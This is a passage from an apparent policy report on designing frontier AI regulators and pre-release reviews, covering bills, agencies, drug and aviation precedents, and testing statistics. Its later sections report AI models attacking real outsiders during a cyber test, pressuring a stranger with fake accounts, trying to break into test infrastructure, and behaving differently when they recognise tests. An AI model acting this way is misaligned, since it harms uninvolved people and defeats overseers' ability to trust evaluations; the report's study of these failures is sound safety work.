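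Several American proposals for AI would put safety powers in departments that have other jobs. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would place mandatory testing in the Department of Energy. That department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy, and its laboratories develop AI. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to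 ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A Cabinet department would have the rank to stand up to other departments, but the president could normally fire its head at will.

### Taxes or industry fees

If taxes fund the regulator, its officials do not depend on the companies they inspect for their salaries. But a legislature can leave it short of money in any budget round, and taxpayers pay for regulating risks that companies create. Fees make the companies pay instead and can grow with the regulator's work. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked the government to consider a one-off or recurring industry levy to supplement or replace tax funding for regulators' AI work, Tech Monitor reported.

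American medicines regulation offers the longest experience with fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review new drugs. The agency used the money to hire reviewers, and reviews became much faster. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after talks between the agency and the industry, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had safety problems more often than other drugs, though the agency disputed their data.

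Who pays therefore seems to matter less than whether the payer can bargain. An AI levy would be safer if it were compulsory and the legislature set the amount, which developers would owe whether their models passed or failed. The total should not rise with AI sales, because the regulator would then have a stake in adoption, as it did in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the regulator's budget first and dividing the cost among the largest developers.

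### Civil-service or market pay

An AI regulator recruits from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees. Some of them will accept ordinary civil-service pay for the sake of the work, and it is cheap and easy to defend, but there are precedents for paying more. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil-service rates for such jobs, though frontier companies can still pay several times as much. Congress lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than other federal agencies because it competes with banks and law firms for staff.

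Special pay only has to be high enough that able people can afford to stay for several years, even if it cannot match the companies' best offers. A regulator that loses its examiners every 18 months has to keep relearning how each company works. Another objection to special pay is that it breeds resentment elsewhere in government.

Higher pay also does little to counter officials' hopes of a later job in the industry. A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not join a company they oversaw, addresses that more directly, but it deters recruits who fear being unemployable when they leave. Paying former officials for some of that period would help. Banning the regulator from hiring from AI companies would be a mistake, because few people outside those companies have trained a frontier model.

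### Expert members or a lay majority

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, its chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or people who have worked with embryos or funded embryo research. People from these specialist groups must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other places.

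This design came from a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984, six years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. Its members reasoned that the questions were not mainly medical or scientific. How long a researcher may keep an embryo alive is a question about what society will tolerate, and a biologist's answer counts for no more than anyone else's. They also thought the public would believe the authority was independent only if no interest group could dominate it.

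Mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases, shows how experts, Parliament and the authority divided the work. Expert panels reviewed the evidence on safety four times between 2011 and 2016. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and in December 2016 the authority decided to allow its cautious use, with each case needing approval.

An AI regulator could work the same way. Its technical staff would establish what a model can do and how sure they are, and a board with a lay majority would decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly holds that in Britain, a government that answers to Parliament must make decisions about acceptable risk, informed by researchers.

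Lay members may end up approving whatever the staff propose. The risk is greater in AI than in embryology, because disputes about a model are often about whether a test measured anything useful, and a briefing may not be enough for a newcomer to judge that. The expert minority should therefore be large and varied enough for experts to disagree in front of the lay members.

### The bodies that exist and the one Australia plans

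Of the four national and European bodies that come up most often, only the EU's already has legal powers over frontier developers.

| Body | Where it sits | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines for refusal |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Test models that companies agree to share |
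| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Department of Commerce | Develop standards and test models by agreement |
| Australia's planned regulator | Would work with the country's AI Safety Institute | Would enforce legal standards and impose penalties |

The AI Office's powers over frontier developers took effect on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has units that promote AI research and adoption in Europe, so the same body is responsible for both promotion and safety. Keeping these functions in separate units offers some protection, but the Atomic Energy Commission also had separate units for promotion and safety.

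Britain's institute has expertise but no powers, and the government has not committed to a regulator. In a September 2026 letter, the minister for AI kept "the full range of potential interventions" open (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had warned him in writing that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies.

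An evaluation institute can also cause accidents. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed the institute among the organisations whose AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Any regulator that runs its own tests needs secure facilities, and someone else to investigate when those facilities fail.

The US center, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, cannot punish anyone. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

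Australia announced its regulator on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes standards for security, risk management and rapid notice of incidents that would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. The government has not yet set the penalties. Companies would also have to accept independent evaluations of their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The plan keeps the regulator and the technical institute separate, though they will work together. This separation lets researchers talk to companies without threatening them, but the regulator will depend on the institute for technical knowledge.

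### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. All three would place the regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
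| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Advanced models need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

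Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, a day after the SAFE AI sponsors released their bill as a discussion draft. Of the three bills, only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

SAFE AI also goes furthest in regulating what companies do internally. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment (a company's own use of a model) as well as before public release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties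 and mandatory incident reporting. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

MONITOR gives the public the simplest assurance, because an advanced model would have to pass a check before it could be sold. But private organisations would do the checking, so their verdicts would be only as good as the government's supervision of them. SAFE AI avoids that problem but needs many more government experts. FRONTIER requires the least from the state. Without binding standards, however, an evaluator can report that a model is dangerous but not that it has broken a federal safety standard.

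That omission conflicts with what many campaigners want. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further (ARI, 2026). Senate negotiators were then considering a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

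The shared choice of the Commerce Department deserves more debate than it has had. The department already exists and has some of the right staff, and placing the regulator there is quicker than building an independent commission. But the department's job is to help American business grow, and its secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. Japan's nuclear agency was in a similar position before Fukushima.

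### The ten gaps in British law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026. Its members found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and named ten gaps:

1. No definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
2. No legal power to gain access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal deployment
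5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No mandatory incident reporting
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it
9. Inadequate liability and redress for people whom AI harms
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

The first gap affects most of the others, because even an inspector with full access to a model cannot fail it until somebody has decided how much risk is too much. The committee also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

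They do not expect a regulator to be enough by itself. They propose five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The convention matters especially to Britain because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

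### Arguments against a new regulator

A regulator may slow useful work, and the delay could be expensive. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra output annually. According to SCL, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 that the government's focus on a narrow view of AI safety could leave Britain behind its competitors and dependent on foreign technology.

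The history of nuclear power supports this worry too. After the 1974 split, the first American reactor to go through the new commission's licensing from the start did not enter service until 2023. Weak demand and competition from gas partly explain the delay, but a regulator that takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for useful products has reason to be slow. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

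The usual reply, which the British committee shares, is that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is incomplete, because distrust holds back adoption only if people can refuse. A better reply is to limit the regulator to the few most capable models and give it deadlines, with enough staff to meet them without approving models before reviewing them properly.

Regulation may also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs £5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with £10 billion and half of revenue for one with £10 million. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 addressed this by varying duties with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Exempting small developers is reasonable only while dangerous models are too expensive for them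 to build, so the regulator should be able to change the threshold.

Large companies may also try to shape the rules. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) welcomes the biggest AI companies' calls for regulation. A month later, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Companies know things that lawmakers need to hear, but if they also write the bill, the public should be able to read it before the vote.

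AI is advancing so quickly that any fixed rule is likely to become outdated. According to Narayan's statement to Parliament, the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about twelvefold in the 18 months before most of SAFE AI's measures took effect. Lawmakers can keep the rules current by writing the goals into the statute and letting the regulator revise the technical standards. However, this would also give officials more discretion, which would make political misuse easier.

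A minister who can block a model can also favour a friendly company or punish one whose chatbot gives unwelcome answers. Giving regulators fixed terms offers limited protection against political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without cause according to Hanson. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of abuse by giving the power to block models to a board instead of one person, listing the dangers that justify a block, and requiring published reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

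Politics would play a part even without a regulator. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A company under informal pressure has no statute to point to and no clear route of appeal, and the public may never learn why a model was delayed. Political misuse seems the most serious of the four objections, but it is a better reason to design the regulator carefully than to have none.

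### Signs of capture and of too few staff

Outsiders can look for several of the failures that the Fukushima inquiry found: companies wrote the justifications for their own exemptions, deadlines passed without consequences, and officials knew about a danger for years without ordering anyone to fix it. A regulator that has never refused an application also needs to explain why. Every applicant may have deserved approval, but Japan's new nuclear authority became more credible once it had turned one down.

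The jobs officials take after leaving a regulator can also be a sign of capture. In a letter, the House of Commons science committee expressed concern that Matt Clifford, who chaired the public research funder ARIA and had advised the prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying role. ARIA is not a regulator, and one appointment does not show capture. A steady flow of senior officials to the companies they used to inspect would be much stronger evidence, particularly if their decisions had become more lenient before they left.

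A captured body also tends to avoid people who might criticise it. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee complained that the AI Security Institute had offered to appear before it on a date when Parliament was in recess. That may have been a scheduling problem, but it would be a bad sign if a regulator did this repeatedly.

An honest regulator can still be too small to do its job. If a thorough examination of one model takes six people two months, a unit of 36 could complete at most 36 examinations a year, and only if nobody was on leave, investigating an incident or preparing a court case. Every major update to a model would add to the queue. An understaffed regulator is fairly easy to spot from outside. It tests only what companies offer, relies on their results because it cannot repeat them, and learns of serious incidents from the company months later or from the press.

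## Examining an AI system before it is released

A pre-release review is an examination that a regulator must finish before a company may release a system. Without one, the regulator has to wait until a product is in use and then show that something is wrong with it. Medicines regulators have decades of experience with such reviews, and the American version took its present form largely because of the sedative thalidomide.

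### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug stunted the limbs of unborn children and damaged their organs. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. By most estimates it harmed around 10,000 children worldwide.

Since 1938, American law had required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. When Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, the file went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety data thin and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. After reading in a British journal that some users had suffered nerve damage, she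 also asked what the drug did in pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell never got to sell thalidomide in the United States, but it had given more than two million tablets to American doctors for what it described as research, and at least 17 children were born there with birth defects caused by the drug.

In October 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected. The company had to wait for approval and prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked. These changes were a slightly odd response to thalidomide, since the old law had kept it off the market and nobody disputed that it worked as a sedative. But the old law had worked only because one official was stubborn. After 1962, an overworked or timid reviewer would delay a drug instead of letting it through.

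No statute in Britain, the EU or the United States puts frontier AI developers under this rule, though licensing under the MONITOR Act would.

Drug companies meet their burden of proof in phases. In phase 1, they give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they test it on up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Each phase exposes more people and begins only if the results so far justify it. The comparison group lets reviewers separate the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. A trial of 3,000 people will usually miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

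### Peltzman and the cost of delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used data from the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for the shortfall. He found little sign that the new drugs that did appear worked any better. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicine purchases.

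Some patients die waiting for an effective drug to be approved. Their deaths rarely appear in newspapers, while injuries to children from an approved drug do, so officials have more reason to fear wrongly approving a drug than wrongly delaying one.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. They also objected to counting every missing drug as a loss. When the agency re-examined about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly 1,000 ineffective. Beta blockers for heart disease, a favourite example of American delay, support both sides. British doctors had a wider choice of them years before American doctors did, but one that American regulators never approved, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it in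 the mid-1970s.

Peltzman's estimate is doubtful, but his point about officials' incentives is sound, and it applies to AI. Delaying a chatbot update by two months does little harm, because people can keep using the old version, but delaying a model that finds security flaws could leave hospitals open to attack. Medicines regulators have partly addressed the problem of delay by setting deadlines, adding reviewers, and giving early access to patients with no other treatment. An AI regulator could similarly let a few vetted organisations use a model while the review continues.

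### Where an AI model differs from a drug

Patients agree to take a drug and receive both its benefits and its risks. But AI can harm people who have never used it, such as victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, so a regulator cannot approve a model merely because its benefits to users outweigh its risks to them.

A drug's rare side effects appear in scattered patients, which gives doctors time to notice a pattern, but AI failures can happen all at once. If someone publishes a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, it may work on every copy of the model the same day.

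Unlike a liver in a clinical trial, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Testing a model can also endanger people who never agreed to take part, whereas a drug trial endangers mainly its volunteers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model it was testing had attacked strangers on the internet.

### Which systems to examine and how much risk to accept

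A regulator cannot examine every AI system in depth, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. The usual starting point is the amount of computing power used in training, because it correlates with capability and a company can measure it before the model is finished. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In 2024, AISI conceded that this kind of proxy was imperfect and could miss dangerous systems. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it, so the regulator also needs the power to require an examination of a model based on its capabilities.

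The British government prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use, as the minister for AI told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach works well for a program that ranks job applicants, but less well for a model that can break into computers, because the model's most dangerous users will not be running a regulated business.

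The next step is to set the acceptable level of risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee placed the lack of one first among the gaps in British law. Medicines regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not allow in a headache pill. For AI, a usable limit specifies a harm and how often it may occur. For example, if a board allows a model with 100 million uses a day to cause at most one serious failure a year, the limit is one failure in 36.5 billion uses. The board should set this limit before testing starts so that it is not tempted to change it to fit the result. Drug companies must state in advance what a trial will measure for the same reason.

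### What each kind of access reveals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. Examiners who can only send queries to a model see what an ordinary customer sees, while other kinds of access let them answer different questions.

| Access | What examiners can find out | What they still cannot see |
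| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | How the finished product responds, including to attempts to defeat its safeguards | Whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer |
| Queries with filters off and written reasoning visible | What the model could do if the filters failed, and how it justified its actions | Anything that influenced the model but does not appear in its reasoning |
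| Model internals | Signs that the model recognises tests, and abilities that further training brings out | What the company knew and decided |
| Training records | Which behaviour the company rewarded, and whether test questions leaked into training | Anything the company failed to record |
| Staff interviews and internal documents | Who objected, which results the company left out, and how much time its testers had | Faults that nobody in the company has noticed |

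AISI's investigation of its July incident shows the value of deeper access to an AI system. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full written reasoning of every model they studied, which they call crucial to understanding the incident. They suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits, but their evidence was indirect because they lacked information about the training.

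Companies worry that giving examiners deep access will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other industries, such as letting a few examiners read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AISI and Anthropic did something similar after the incident, when a small group from each organisation studied the complete transcripts and a larger group saw redacted versions.

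### The EU's legal power and Britain's voluntary access

EU law lets officials demand access to an AI model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces that article of the AI Act, gives two grounds for evaluating a model. Either the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it complies, or there is a systemic risk to investigate. Before demanding access, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

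The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets officials ask for the model's weights, the systems that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can set a minimum connection speed so that a company cannot grant access that is too slow for large-scale testing. They can also make the company stop logging their work. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train the next version to pass the tests.

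In Britain, AISI has to ask companies for access to their models before release, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that cooperation does not guarantee it. In practice AISI has obtained a great deal. To study its incident, it had the models' reasoning and versions with the cybersecurity filters off, from more than one company. A friendly company may well show more to researchers who cannot fine it than to a regulator that can. But the company can stop cooperating, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

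EU officials can evaluate a model before its release, but nothing obliges them to finish by then. They can keep a model off the market as an urgent measure, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. A company that hears nothing from them can release its model, much as an American drug company could with a new drug before 1962.

### What a clean test result proves

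Examiners with good access still face a problem of numbers. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and examiners run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For small p the answer is close to

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would get through all 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

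If a drug trial with 3,000 patients finds no case of some side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If 100,000 people then take the drug, up to 100 of them may suffer the side effect. An AI model with the same limit on its failure rate and 100 million uses a day could fail up to 100,000 times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures at 100 million uses a day |
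| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 110 billion | 1 in 36.5 billion | About one a year |

The last row is the limit that the imaginary board set, and no regulator could run the number of tests it requires. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so meeting the limit would then take even more tests.

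The formula also assumes the trials are independent, but in AI tests they often are not. Examiners may write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If a model reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, they have in effect run 30 trials, not 3,000, and the bound is nearly 1 in 10.

Even a huge number of independent trials covers only the situations the examiners thought of. Real users write in other languages, make odd requests and connect the model to software that no examiner has seen. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against someone who uses a program to try a million phrasings and then shares the one that worked.

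Models can also distort results by cheating. AISI built a monitor to catch cheating in its tests and treats the number of cases it found as a minimum. In one case, staff had set up a hacking task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and leaves examiners unsure what they measured.

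### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They showed each model records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each of the three main commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Developers have released stronger models since.

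A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge, and AISI's incident shows how hard it is to tell whether it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described its targets as part of the simulation.

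Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed this case offline. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They paused Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary to add evidence that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. After about four such edits, the model usually answered, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it still attacked. With 16 edits it attacked in every run, and when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Examiners who question a model therefore learn little about what it will do.

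The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to compare eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's later models tried far less often. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

This may be progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer Claude models are safer or simply better at spotting tests of their conduct. The newer models raised the possibility that they were in such a test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's results may instead understate how well it behaves. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better if it had believed them. Opus 5.5's perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three,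 if each of the 100 exercises counts as one independent trial.

Other findings from 2026 are mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in conversation and in control of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. But suspicion did not reliably change the outcome. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then poured the liquid it had raised concerns about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on models' answers. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks does not show that the model was unaware.

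Reviewers can do several things about this:

- They can measure how easily models recognise each test, as Li and colleagues do, and give less weight to the obvious ones.
- With access to a model's internals, they can suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and run it again. Researchers whom Li and colleagues cite have changed models' safety-related behaviour this way.
- They can treat bad behaviour in a test as serious even if the model thought it was in a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues advise.
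- They can narrow the conclusion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once a model is known to behave differently under test, safety claims have to shrink accordingly. "The model does not attack outsiders" becomes "the model did not attack outsiders in exercises that it could often recognise".

The developer of an AI system should not control the tools used to examine it before release. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, companies used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested those same models.

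### Reading the developer's safety case

Since testing cannot show that serious failures are rare enough, a developer has to combine test results with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. As with drugs after 1962, the company has to make the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

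A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. A model that seems unable to cause the harm may be hiding the ability, or may need only better tools to acquire it. Safeguards may fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. The claim that a model would not try rests mostly on tests of its behaviour, which are least reliable when the model recognises them as tests.

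Examiners can establish a very low failure rate by combining evidence about separate safeguards, even when testing the whole system would take too many trials. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 requests, and a separate filter misses at most one in 1,000 of those answers. Together they let through about one in a million, and examiners can check each part with roughly 3,000 trials instead of three million. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the model and the filter fail independently. An attacker who writes in code might get past both at once, so a reviewer should spend more time checking for independence than on the individual test scores.

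A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The manufacturers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors. Its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they had not looked hard for dangers. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume a new model is safe when the previous one caused no disaster.

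Regulators can guard against this by having a second team attack the safety case, using tests it chooses itself. Brundage and colleagues similarly want examiners to define their own measures, not merely confirm the company's, and propose grading how much certainty an audit provides.

### Reaching a decision

The regulator can then approve the model, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more evidence. The law has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the company may then release the model, it can gain by answering questions slowly. If it has to wait for a decision, it has a reason to supply good evidence quickly, and the regulator needs enough staff to keep the wait short.

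A regulator can set conditions that stage a release somewhat like a drug trial. It might first allow 10,000 vetted users, then a million, then everyone, and review the results at each stage. This works for frequent, survivable faults but works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one user is enough to cause the harm. It doesn't work at all if the company publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

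Because models change, an approval should cover a particular version with particular safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Approval of a new drug works the same way, since a company that wants to change the active ingredient has to apply again.

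### How a weak review shows itself

Lack of time is often the first sign of a superficial examination. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that rapid development and the rising cost of computing power were putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models. If a company gave examiners a model on Monday and released it on Friday, the examiners probably did little more than repeat the company's own tests.

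A published verdict of "no dangerous behaviour found" means little if the report leaves out how many independent trials the examiners ran, because 30 clean trials support a much weaker conclusion than 30,000. A report on a frontier model that doesn't mention whether the model recognised the tests omits one of the main reasons to doubt them. Readers also have reason to worry if the examiners saw only what a customer sees, tested a different version from the one on sale, or dismissed every failure as a product of the simulation.

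People with no technical knowledge can check what a review changed. A demanding examiner will sometimes delay a release, require a new safeguard or restrict who may use a model. If a regulator has reviewed twenty models and every one came out on the date its developer had already announced, the reviews probably did not influence the releases.

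## Choosing who does the checking: officials, company staff or hired auditors

A regulator that can order a review still needs people to carry it out. It can send its own inspectors, let some of the company's employees check on its behalf, or rely on outside auditors.

| | Government inspectors | Company staff acting for the regulator | Outside auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Expertise** | Usually behind the company's | Best knowledge of the product | Can be high, and they can compare companies |
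| **Cost** | Taxpayers or a levy pay | Cheap for the state | The company usually pays |
| **Speed** | Slow if there are too few inspectors | Fast | Fast if there are enough auditors |
| **Conflict of interest** | Political pressure, and hopes of a job in the industry | The company sets their pay and promotion | They want the company to hire them again |

Most regulators combine these arrangements. Delegation, in which a regulator hands part of its checking to the company's staff or to private bodies, is routine in aviation because no agency could hire enough specialists. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office reported that designated outsiders did more than 90% of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) certification work. Under this system, American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. But the FAA also delegated much of the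 work on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two 737 MAXs crashed abroad within five months of each other.

### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at aircraft companies to check designs, and they reported directly to the agency. In 2005 it adopted Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company selects and manages a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised it.

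Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

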